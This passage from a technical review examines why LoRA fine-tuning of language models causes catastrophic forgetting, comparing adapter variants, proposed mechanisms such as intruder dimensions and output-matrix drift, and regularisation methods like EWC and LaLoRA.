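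LoRA also reduced learning proportionally more than forgetting in *A Deafening Silence*, where Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured learning as the fall in loss on Korean text, and forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 16 reduced forgetting by 12.0%, from 0.137 to 0.121, and learning by 27.1%.

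The 12% figure depends heavily on the learning rate used for full fine-tuning. Han and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵, but full fine-tuning learned most at 10⁻⁴, where its forgetting was 0.629. If they had followed the 2024 procedure and used the rate at which each method learned most, the same LoRA result of 0.121 would have been an 81% reduction in forgetting. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, full fine-tuning forgot almost nothing but learned 53.8% less.

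### Choosing among adapters

Some of the many LoRA variants initialise the adapter using a singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix W, which writes W as a sum of simple components ranked by how strongly each affects the output. PiSSA starts from the strongest components and MiLoRA from the weakest. *Least but not Last* (2026) proposes starting from the middle ones to get a better trade-off between performance and forgetting. DoRA learns the size and direction of each row of weights separately. OFT and HRA multiply the weights by rotations or reflections instead of adding to them.

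In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA, OFT and HRA. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, with three runs per setting and a separately chosen learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. LoRA caused the least forgetting in six of the eight language settings, and in three of four settings where they taught an image generator to draw a particular cat.

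PiSSA generally caused more forgetting than LoRA. With equal learning rates and adapter sizes, it caused the most forgetting in every complete comparison on the language models. After code training with the chosen learning rates, Llama's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.011 with LoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA. PiSSA scored higher than LoRA on one programming test (40.5% versus 37.0%) and slightly lower on another (53.9% versus 54.8%). DoRA scored higher than LoRA in six of the ten language comparisons, usually with slightly more forgetting. OFT and HRA restrict how the weights can change, partly to preserve what the model has learned, but neither had a consistent advantage.

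These results support choosing ordinary LoRA over its more elaborate variants. They don't show whether LoRA beats full fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues didn't test. The forgetting was also small. A 0.011 rise in loss means perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only about 1%, which few users would notice. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, however, ordinary LoRA lowered models' scores on general benchmarks by about 15 points. LoRA alone can therefore be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on the training data and how the developer trains the model.

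### Deleting weights instead of adding them

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes "Deletion Tuning", an alternative to LoRA that also makes a lightweight change to a frozen model. The method either keeps each weight at its pretrained value or sets it to zero. Lu, Yang and colleagues apply it to one matrix in each layer, the gate projection, which controls how strongly different internal features pass through.

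Each weight in that matrix gets a trainable score. During training, the model multiplies the weight by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the score. This dependence becomes steeper as training continues, until the multiplier works almost like an on-off switch. At the end, weights with positive scores keep their original values and the rest become zero. In the main experiments, fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights became zero.

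Lu and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model writes itself. With Deletion Tuning, the average over six general benchmarks stayed within one point of the base model throughout. Full fine-tuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points below the base model. LoRA and a method that trains randomly selected weights lost up to 5.4 points. That figure covers both methods, so LoRA's own largest loss may have been smaller.

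At 8 billion parameters, Deletion Tuning scored 83.6% on GSM8K, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning and 83.4% for LoRA at rank 1, so it didn't keep old abilities by learning less. At 1 billion parameters, it scored only 54.4%, about six points below full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 4, so learning less may explain some of its better retention there.

The number of changed weights doesn't seem to explain the result. One version of the random method trained 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning removed, and Lu and colleagues conclude that deletion itself keeps forgetting low. But the random method also picked its weights from the whole model and could change them by any amount. A fairer test would train the same weights that Deletion Tuning deleted.

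The comparison with LoRA is also limited because Lu and colleagues used only ranks 1 and 4 and a single learning rate, so they may not have found LoRA's best trade-off. They measured forgetting only under reinforcement learning, although they also tried Deletion Tuning with supervised fine-tuning, where a 3-billion-parameter model learned as much as with full fine-tuning. Deletion Tuning needs more memory than LoRA during training, since it stores a score for every weight in the matrices it covers.

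### What could explain the disagreement

**Learning rate** is the best-supported explanation, because several researchers varied it while holding other things fixed. Changing it reversed the ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning in experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' comparison of adapters, LoRA forgot the most in only one language setting, where the procedure had selected a high learning rate for it. Most published comparisons can't rule out an effect of learning rate. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods, and only seven clearly documented choosing among at least three learning rates for each method on separate validation data.

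LoRA protects against forgetting at high learning rates. Han and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using LoRA at ten times the usual learning rate for full fine-tuning, and forgetting was 0.062. When they trained it at the same rate without an adapter, freezing only the output matrix, forgetting was 5.13 and the model got worse at the target task. But full fine-tuning doesn't need such a high rate, so LoRA's advantage in practice is smaller than this difference.

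The findings on rank are harder to interpret. Biderman and colleagues found that lower ranks forgot less, but Liu and colleagues found that higher ranks generally had better trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Both findings would hold if a lower rank reduces forgetting mainly by reducing learning. A low rank is therefore not a safe default, especially for a sequence of tasks, where Shuttleworth and colleagues found the lowest ranks did worst.

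The choice of **target modules**, the matrices that receive training, can greatly affect forgetting. LoRA normally freezes the output matrix, which turns the model's last internal vector into a score for every possible next token. When Han and colleagues trained this matrix alongside the adapter on Korean, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820. The choice of layers made much less difference in a small experiment with BERT. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* reports average forgetting of 2.9% with an adapter on the last layer only and 2.6% with adapters on all layers. Biderman and colleagues found that adapters on the feed-forward matrices accounted for most of the learning on code, but they didn't measure how this choice affected forgetting.

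The **type and amount of data** affect how much a model forgets, but they may not determine which method forgets more. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics in English is closer than code to Llama-2's pretraining data, which could explain why a smaller adapter was enough to learn it. They also found that forgetting generally increased with longer training under both methods. In the clinical study, the larger training set increased both methods' losses but narrowed the gap between them from 4.1 points to 3.0, so the amount of data doesn't explain why LoRA did worse.

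A more speculative explanation is that the studies differed in both **metric** and **starting model**. Biderman and colleagues started from a base Llama-2 model, which had no instruction tuning, and tested it on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities it gave the options. That model had little instruction-following ability to lose, and the tests wouldn't have detected the loss. Abonizio and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, and LoRA's largest loss was in instruction following. The chat models in the original TRACE experiments also declined most in instruction following under LoRA. LoRA may therefore protect knowledge better than it protects the habits a model learns late in its training. Testing this would require fine-tuning the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same data, with a full search of learning rates for each method.

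## What causes the forgetting

A high learning rate can make a LoRA-trained model forget more, but that doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the best remedy depends on which of them are at work. They are hard to tell apart because, during training, the adapter gets larger, new directions appear in the weight matrices, and the outputs on old text drift further from the originals, all at the same time. These changes all tend to correlate with forgetting, whether or not they cause it. Experiments that change one and hold the others fixed are much more informative than correlations alone.

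### Intruder dimensions

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into components, each with an input direction and an output direction (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value). Each component takes the part of an input that lies along its input direction, multiplies it by the strength, and outputs the result along its output direction.

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of them still closely matched a pretrained one. After LoRA, some matched none. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

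max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the maximum is over all the pretrained singular vectors xᵢ, and ε is a chosen cut-off such as 0.5. It may seem odd that a vector can be nearly perpendicular to every one of a complete set of axes, but in many dimensions this is easy. A vector made of equal parts of 4,096 perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

LoRA tends to create intruder dimensions because it restricts its whole change to at most r directions, where r is the adapter's rank, so a single direction can become stronger than most of the pretrained components. In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared with adapters up to rank 256. They disappeared at rank 2,048, at least after training on mathematics.

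When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa at various learning rates, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.971). The correlation was weaker in Llama-2-7B, at 0.59. They then tested for a causal link by weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered target accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained components of similar strength made forgetting worse.

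This is good evidence that intruders do harm, though the comparison is a little unfair. Pretrained components carry old knowledge, so weakening them was bound to cause damage. A better control would weaken an equally large non-intruder part of the adapter's change. Two thirds of the forgetting also remained after the intruders were weakened.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong an adapter must be before an intruder appears in a given layer. Suppose a developer multiplies a trained adapter by s, so that s = 1 leaves it unchanged. The first intruder should appear at

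s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

where γ is LoRA's scaling factor α/r, σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, and θ̄ is the layer's critical strength. If θ̄ is 3 and the adapter's strongest component has strength 2 after scaling, s* is 1.5, so the adapter would have to be 50% stronger to create an intruder.

The critical strength depends only on the pretrained matrix. If that matrix has p singular values σᵢ, and c is its shorter side divided by its longer side, then

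φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀)

where z₀ is a value just above the largest singular value. The derivation assumes that the adapter's strongest direction is random relative to the pretrained ones.

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters across seven models, scanning 9,840 layers. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold on 82% of layers. Giving every layer its adapter's median measured threshold did about as well, at 83%, but that requires measuring the thresholds first and can't show which layers are most at risk. The formula was good at separating layers with intruders from those without, with an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real adapters typically created intruders at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

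To test whether crossing the threshold matters for forgetting, the researchers strengthened either only the layers predicted to be above it or only the other layers, keeping the total change to the weights the same. In Mistral-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers predicted to be above the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened the others. The location of a change can therefore matter a great deal even when its size is fixed. However, the experiment used twice the adapter's trained strength, and a model with a perplexity of 9,340 is useless. In Qwen and Llama models, the damage differed between the two cases by a factor of only about 1.5.

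The formula also suggests a remedy: lowering α in each layer to keep the adapter below the threshold. On Mistral-7B, the most fragile model, this reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without hurting the target task. But lowering α uniformly across layers, by the same average amount, worked about equally well, and halving the learning rate worked better, reducing the rise to 1.12. Both alternatives weaken the whole adapter, so these results don't show that developers need to target intruders specifically. In practice, the formula is useful for judging in advance how strong an adapter a given model can tolerate. On Qwen, which was well below its threshold, this remedy correctly changed almost nothing.

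Intruders can't be a general cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning creates hardly any and still forgets. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 350 to 385 directions per matrix, so the strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to become an intruder. Yet full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA when Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the two at equal accuracy.

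LoRA may also do damage without intruders. In *SDC-LoRA*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that adapters that start among a matrix's weakest directions gradually shift towards its strongest ones. The researchers believe these strongest directions hold most of the pretrained knowledge. Counting intruders could miss this shift entirely. When Xie and Alanwar constructed changes along the strongest pretrained directions, no intruders appeared, whatever the strength of the change.

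### Overlap between tasks

A more traditional explanation is that a new task interferes with an old one when both depend on the same directions in the weights. LoRA's update doesn't change a layer's output for an old input that is orthogonal to every row of A, so there should be less forgetting when tasks overlap less.

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for this relationship:

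F = a(1 − cos²θ) + b

F is the forgetting, a and b are fitted constants, and θ is the smallest angle between one task's gradient directions and the other's. On artificial tasks built to have particular angles, the term in brackets had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting.

But in the formula, forgetting rises as the angle between tasks grows. With Steele's fitted constants (a = 1.93 and b = −0.07), F is 0.41 at 30 degrees and 1.38 at 60 degrees. Overlap should produce the opposite trend. The rise is also hard to reconcile with Steele's own derivation, in which the main interference term shrinks to zero as the tasks become perpendicular. Steele suggests that the more distinct tasks in these experiments were also harder and easier to forget. That might be true of real tasks, but it is a strange explanation for artificial ones, where Steele says such confounding factors were controlled.

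On real images, the result was the opposite. Steele used LoRA to train a vision model on ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images. The correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so pairs of tasks with larger angles between them tended to show less forgetting. Steele attributes this to pretrained features, which help similar tasks transfer and so reduce forgetting between them, but that would make the correlation positive. Six of the seven layers showed a positive correlation when Steele analysed them separately. With only eight to ten pairs of tasks, none of these correlations is reliable.

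Other research better supports the ordinary version of the overlap explanation. *Investigating and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Medical Knowledge Injection* reports that teaching a language model new medical content mainly damaged its knowledge of related topics and left unrelated knowledge almost intact. *Provable Forgetting Bounds Drive Capacity Savings* gives a mathematical limit on the interference when each task's adapter is orthogonal to the earlier ones. The limit depends on the strength of the singular directions left outside the earlier task's adapter, so protecting an adapter's directions doesn't protect what the adapter didn't capture.

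Some of the interference may be unnecessary for learning the new task. In *SLoRA*, Yang, Liao and colleagues trained a model on two tasks, then deleted the less important components of the second task's LoRA update, which improved performance on the first task. They conclude that later updates contain noise that accumulates and damages performance on earlier tasks. Unlike most of the evidence about angles, this result comes from an intervention, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from noise and how much from real conflict between the tasks.

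### Which features the adapter disturbs

Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, studied a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two layers, takes random numbers as input, and learns each task by imitating a fixed "teacher" network. In the main example, each teacher has five hidden units and the learner has ten, so it has room for both tasks. The researchers train the network on the first task with ordinary training, then freeze its first layer and train a LoRA adapter on the second task. Each task has its own output weights, so any forgetting comes from changes to the features that the tasks share.

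When the number of inputs is very large, the randomness of training averages out, and a small set of equations describes the errors on both tasks at every moment. These equations track how closely the adapter's directions align with the frozen weights and with the features each teacher uses.

The main result is that LoRA's protection against forgetting depends on how far training on the first task had gone. If that training stopped before individual hidden units had come to represent particular features of the task, LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning. If the units had already specialised in this way, LoRA reused them for the second task and caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. A low rank limits how many directions the adapter changes, but it doesn't prevent those changes from affecting features the first task needs.

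Marchetta and colleagues then prevented the adapter from changing the hidden units on which the first task relied most. Forgetting fell sharply, even when they compared methods at equal performance on the second task. The model forgot much more when they protected random units or the least important ones, so the benefit came from choosing the right units and not just from training fewer.

In this theory, before specialisation, forgetting was worst when tasks were moderately similar. Very different tasks used separate features, and nearly identical tasks could share features without conflict, but moderately similar tasks changed the same features in incompatible ways. This may be why attempts to find a linear relationship between overlap and forgetting give inconsistent results.

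The same ranking of methods appeared in a small network trained on handwritten digits and in ResNet-18, a larger image network. This ranking has not yet been tested on language models. It is also unclear whether a pretrained language model counts as specialised in this sense, and the answer could differ from one ability to another.

The direction of a change also matters in the simplified theory of attention in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026). The paper models a transformer with a single attention head repeated at every layer. As tokens pass through the layers, their vectors gather around the strongest direction of one attention matrix. An adapter moves this gathering point, and the paper uses the movement as a stand-in for forgetting. The movement stays small if the gap between the matrix's two largest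 eigenvalues is large compared with the part of the adapter's change that pulls away from the strongest direction. A change of the same size that reinforces that direction makes the model more stable. The theory also has thresholds in the size of the change and in the number of layers, beyond which the tokens gather somewhere else.

### Tokens missing from the new data

Han and colleagues found that much of the forgetting in full fine-tuning can come from the output matrix. The score of token t is the product of that token's row in the matrix, wₜ, and the model's last internal vector h. If the model gives token t a probability of pₜ, the gradient for the row is

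(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and pₜh if it isn't.

Training moves each row against its gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards h and all the others move away. If an English word never appears in the Korean text used for fine-tuning, its row only moves away from h, and the model becomes less and less likely to produce it.

Each of these pushes is tiny because pₜ is, but AdamW divides a parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, plus a small constant ε that is normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is always 10⁻⁷, the step is 10⁻⁷/(10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸), or 91% of the learning rate, which is nearly as large as for a parameter whose gradient is ten thousand times bigger. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces the step to 0.1% of the learning rate, while the step for the parameter with the larger gradient is still 91% of the learning rate.

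To locate the forgetting, Han and colleagues froze different groups of parameters while training models on Korean. Freezing the parts of the output matrix that receive the smallest gradients removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting in five of six models, with no loss of learning. The sixth had collapsed during training. Freezing the same number of parameters in the body of those five models removed between 0.4% and 12%. Raising ε for the output matrix alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting across seven models of up to 12 billion parameters. These results are strong evidence that much of the forgetting arises in the output matrix, but only when the new data lacks much of the old vocabulary. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the output matrix removed less than 3% of the forgetting.

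Ordinary LoRA avoids this problem by freezing the output matrix, which is why forgetting rose 23-fold when Han and colleagues trained that matrix alongside the adapter in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen uses a single matrix for both reading and producing tokens, which might have exaggerated the effect, but forgetting also rose 16-fold in TinyLlama, where the two are separate. Raising ε for the trained output matrix removed 91% of Qwen's forgetting, but with ordinary LoRA the reduction was only 12%. Some of LoRA's protection therefore comes from freezing the output matrix, but drift in that matrix can't explain the forgetting that still occurs when it is frozen.

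The damage is also hard to repair later. Removing the drift shared by the missing tokens' rows reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Han and colleagues suggest that by then the rows also contain adjustments that partly protect the old abilities, and that editing the rows disrupts this protection. Shrinking intruders after training worked better, which is another sign that the two mechanisms are distinct.

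### A model with no room left

Forgetting may be unavoidable once a model has used all its storage capacity, because it can then store new information only by discarding old information. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters could hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

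Models of this size were trained from scratch on various mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. A larger share of Spanish led to worse English. The models learned both languages at once and had no earlier knowledge to overwrite, so this is direct evidence of a limit on capacity.

Next they fine-tuned two 6-million-parameter models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on English. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. In further tests, weak penalties let all the models reach a set level of Spanish but caused severe forgetting. With strong penalties, small or heavily trained models never reached that level, even after 100 passes through the data. Among models with equal pretraining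 loss, larger ones forgot less.

Marek and colleagues inferred a model's spare capacity from its size and pretraining rather than measuring how much information it held. Long pretraining might also make a model's weights more sensitive to change, which would increase forgetting even in a model with spare capacity. Most of their models had no more than 46 million parameters, so it isn't clear how close today's large models are to being full. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the level that caused problems in their experiments.

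This limit also applies to LoRA. W + (α/r)BA has as many entries as W, so while the adapter is active, the model has no more capacity than a fully fine-tuned one. But the capacity experiments all used full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning only once, on a 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematics, where LoRA learned less and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for both, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since it generally needs a higher one.

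### Step size and rank

Learning rate can affect forgetting even when the model learns the same amount. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates until they reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. Models pretrained at a higher learning rate also forgot less, so a base model's vulnerability to forgetting depends partly on its pretraining.

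This is an intervention, but it doesn't show what the larger steps damage. With LoRA, they may push more layers past the intruder threshold. In Xie and Alanwar's Mistral experiment, halving the learning rate cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%.

The evidence on how LoRA rank affects forgetting is contradictory. Biderman and colleagues found more forgetting at higher ranks, and so does *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), which compares rank 1 with rank 64. In Marchetta and colleagues' theory, raising the rank improves learning only until the rank matches the number of features in the new task, but forgetting keeps increasing beyond that point.

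*Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (2024) reports no such benefit from a low rank. Adapters of rank 8 and 16 changed the weights less than an adapter of rank 32, but changed the model's outputs at least as much. Steele argues that rank hardly matters unless the tasks are similar, and calls forgetting in the CIFAR-100 experiment "approximately rank-invariant". However, forgetting was 8.6% at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16, which makes it more than 1.5 times as high at rank 8 as at rank 4.

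One reason for the confusion is that an adapter may not use all of its rank. A rank-64 adapter can put almost all of its change into two or three directions, and would then behave much like a rank-3 adapter. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) describes a penalty that makes adapters spread their change over more directions. In experiments on three models, the penalty lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text at every rank from 16 upwards, and the adapters usually fit the training data as well or nearly as well as before. This is consistent with the idea that concentrated changes do the most damage, unless the penalty also made the changes smaller overall.

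The effect of rank can also reverse when training includes old data. In *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026), a model learned a series of factual updates with replay and retained more at higher ranks, with little gain beyond about rank 64. One measure of retention rose from 0.846 at rank 8 to 0.979. With replay, the adapter has to store the old facts as well as the new ones, so a small adapter runs out of capacity.

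Narula, Sharma and colleagues, in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, propose a threshold for rank. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on medical exam questions and tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They report that when the ratio of rank r to d is below about 1, the model forgets all subjects about equally, and that above 1, forgetting depends on how close a subject is to medicine. But their abstract doesn't define d, so the threshold can't guide the choice of rank. If d is the width of a weight matrix, as is common, the threshold would be at a rank in the thousands, where LoRA is no longer low-rank and saves no memory. The rank of 16 used in their comparison of target accuracy would be far below it. They also report that rank had a highly significant effect on forgetting, which means the differences are unlikely to be due to chance but doesn't show how large they are.

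Experiments on rank will probably keep producing conflicting results until researchers compare adapters at equal performance on the target task, with the scaling and learning rate tuned for each rank. For example, if α stays constant as the rank r rises, the scaling factor α/r falls.

### How the explanations fit together

| Proposed cause | Best evidence | Tested with LoRA on language models? | What should reduce forgetting |
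|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder dimensions | Interventions on trained adapters | Yes, up to 8 billion parameters | A weaker adapter, or one that spreads its change more evenly |
| Overlap between tasks | Mostly correlations | Yes, but the angle formula only on RoBERTa | Keeping new changes away from directions that old tasks use |
| Changes to specialised features | Exact theory and interventions on small networks | No | Protecting the most important features |
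| Drift in the output matrix | Interventions during training | Yes, up to 1.1 billion parameters | Keeping the output matrix frozen, or slowing changes to missing tokens |
| Lack of capacity | Controlled training of very small models | Only one comparison, which didn't vary capacity | A larger base model, or one with less pretraining |
| Large steps | Interventions on the learning rate | Yes | A lower learning rate and more steps |

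Most of these explanations are compatible. A model with no spare capacity has to forget something whatever the learning rate, and training steps that are too large can cause forgetting even when capacity is plentiful. Drift in the output matrix occurs only if the matrix is trainable and the new data lacks old tokens, so it may add to the other causes or be absent.

Explanations of forgetting conflict most over which directions an adapter should avoid. If forgetting comes from overlap, an adapter should avoid the directions that matter most to the pretrained model. But a strong change that avoids those directions can become an intruder. In Xie and Alanwar's tests with artificial changes, concentrated changes in random directions always created intruders, while those along the strongest pretrained directions never did. Methods that force the adapter away from important directions might therefore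 replace damage from overlap with damage from intruders, unless they also limit the strength of the adapter's changes.

Where a penalty should act also depends on the explanation. A penalty on the model's internal activations could detect the effects of an intruder or a disturbed feature, but it would miss drift in the output matrix, which comes after the last activation. A penalty on next-token probabilities would detect all three, as long as it is applied to text that uses the affected abilities and tokens.

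Replay should help against nearly all of these causes, because old examples raise the loss whenever old abilities get worse, whichever part of the model is responsible. Its success is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation. The exception is lack of capacity, where replay can influence which abilities the model loses but can't add the capacity to keep them all.

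## Protecting the weights

Replay needs old examples throughout training, and developers often don't have them. Weight-space regularisation penalises or restricts changes to the parameters instead, so the training data can come entirely from the new task.

Some of these methods use no old data at all. Others need a small sample to estimate which parameters the old abilities depend on, but the developer can discard it before fine-tuning begins. The extra computation is also small. A training step with LaLoRA, the method described in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, took about 0.8 seconds, of which the penalty took 0.006. Most of the methods have one main setting, such as a strength λ, which a developer can raise to retain more or lower to learn more.

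### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which dates from 2017. It starts from the question of how much the loss on old data, L_old, rises when the parameters move. Let θ* be the parameters at the end of the old training, and let Δᵢ = θᵢ − θᵢ* be the change in parameter i. For small changes,

L_old(θ) ≈ L_old(θ*) + Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope of the old loss along parameter i, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, or curvatures. If the old training had converged, the slopes are close to zero and the middle term disappears. The remaining rise depends only on the curvature. A parameter with high curvature does a lot of damage when it moves, and one with low curvature does little.

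H has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is far too many to store, so EWC keeps only the diagonal entries. It estimates each of these with the Fisher information

Fᵢ = E[(∂ ln p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)²]

where x is an old input and y is an output drawn from the model's own predictions. This needs only the ordinary gradients that training already computes. A squared slope can stand in for a curvature because the second derivative of −ln p equals (∂ ln p)² − (∂²p)/p. Averaged over all possible outputs, the last term is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1, so it vanishes. The average squared slope therefore equals the average curvature, provided that the model's predictions match the data. Many researchers take y from the dataset instead of sampling it, which is cheaper but less accurate. They call this version the empirical Fisher.

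The model then trains on

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0 and have Fisher values of 9 and 1. The new task's loss is ½(a + b − 1)², which is lowest when a and b add up to 1. The old task's loss rises by approximately ½(9a² + b²).

| Penalty | a | b | a + b | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
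| Plain L2, strength 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Plain L2 regularisation penalises movement in all parameters equally, so it doesn't favour moving b, the safer one. At the strength shown, it therefore does almost three times as much damage as EWC with λ = 0.1 for the same amount of learning. With λ = 10, EWC protects the old task almost perfectly, but the model learns only a tenth of what the new task requires.

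EWC's main theoretical weakness is that it measures curvature only at the starting point. If the old loss in the example also contained the term 5b⁴, the Fisher estimate would miss it completely, because the term's curvature at b = 0 is zero. But at b = 0.83, the term would add about 2.3 to the old loss, six times the rise that the approximation predicts. A local measurement is least likely to hold for the parameters that EWC leaves free to move furthest.

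### Many adapters for one weight change

LoRA adds a further complication. The model uses only the product BA, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible matrix C with r rows and columns,

(BC)(C⁻¹A) = BA

If A and B are single numbers, as they can be at rank 1, B = 2 and A = 3 give a product of 6, and so do B = 6 and A = 1. The model behaves identically in both cases, but the sum of squares is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second. Penalising the entries of A and B is therefore different from penalising the change to the weights.

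Computing Fisher values separately for A and B doesn't solve this problem. Suppose B and A are both 1, and the loss depends on their product, which has Fisher information F. The penalties below use λ = 1.

| New B | New A | Product | Penalty on the product | Separate penalties on B and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.00005F | 0.01F |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.022F | 0.01F |

The separate penalties treat the two moves as equally harmful, although one leaves the model nearly unchanged and the other changes it a lot. For small moves, the product changes by AδB + BδA. Squaring this gives a term in δB², a term in δA² and a cross term, 2AB·δA·δB. The separate penalties leave out the cross term, which records whether the two changes cancel or reinforce each other. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, prove the same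 result for full matrices. (They are a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who studied spurious forgetting.)

### LaLoRA

LaLoRA applies an EWC-style penalty to the entries of A and B. It is named after the Laplace approximation, which describes uncertainty about each parameter with a bell curve centred on its current value. The bell curve is narrow when the loss has high curvature in that parameter. Penalising each parameter for moving away from the centre of its bell curve, more strongly when the bell curve is narrow, gives the same squared penalty as EWC.

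Before fine-tuning, LaLoRA attaches a new adapter, passes a small batch of data that stands in for the old data through the model, and squares the gradient for each entry of A and B to estimate its Fisher information. It then fine-tunes the adapter on the target task, while the penalty pulls each entry towards its initial value with a strength that depends on this estimate.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with rank-16 adapters on two matrices in each attention layer and fifteen passes through GSM8K. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. With ordinary LoRA, the model scored 60.9% on these benchmarks and 24.8% on GSM8K. With LaLoRA, and a λ chosen on validation data to favour retention, it scored 64.9% and 24.0%. LaLoRA therefore retained 4 points more general accuracy than ordinary LoRA but scored 0.8 points lower on GSM8K.

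The full set of results shows when the Fisher estimates are worth having. These are averages over three runs:

| Method | General average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Plain L2, weak | 62.4 | 26.2 |
| LaLoRA, weak | 62.7 | 26.2 |
| Plain L2, strong | 65.7 | 19.1 |
| LaLoRA, strong | 65.7 | 24.9 |

When the penalty is weak, LaLoRA is barely better than plain L2, which uses no old data. When it is strong, the two retain equally well, but L2 lowers the GSM8K score by almost 6 points, while LaLoRA does not lower it. We would expect this from the two-parameter example, because a strong uniform penalty stops every parameter from moving, while a selective one leaves some free to learn.

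The advantage doesn't fully carry over to MATH, a harder set of problems. With strong penalties, LaLoRA scored 65.9% on the general benchmarks and 6.6% on MATH, while L2 scored 65.7% and 7.6%. At a moderate strength, LaLoRA scored 63.2% and 9.9%, the same as MIGU, which updates only the parameters linked to a layer's largest outputs and makes no Fisher estimate. All the MATH scores were below 10%, and repeated runs often differed by a point or more, so these results aren't reliable enough to rank the methods.

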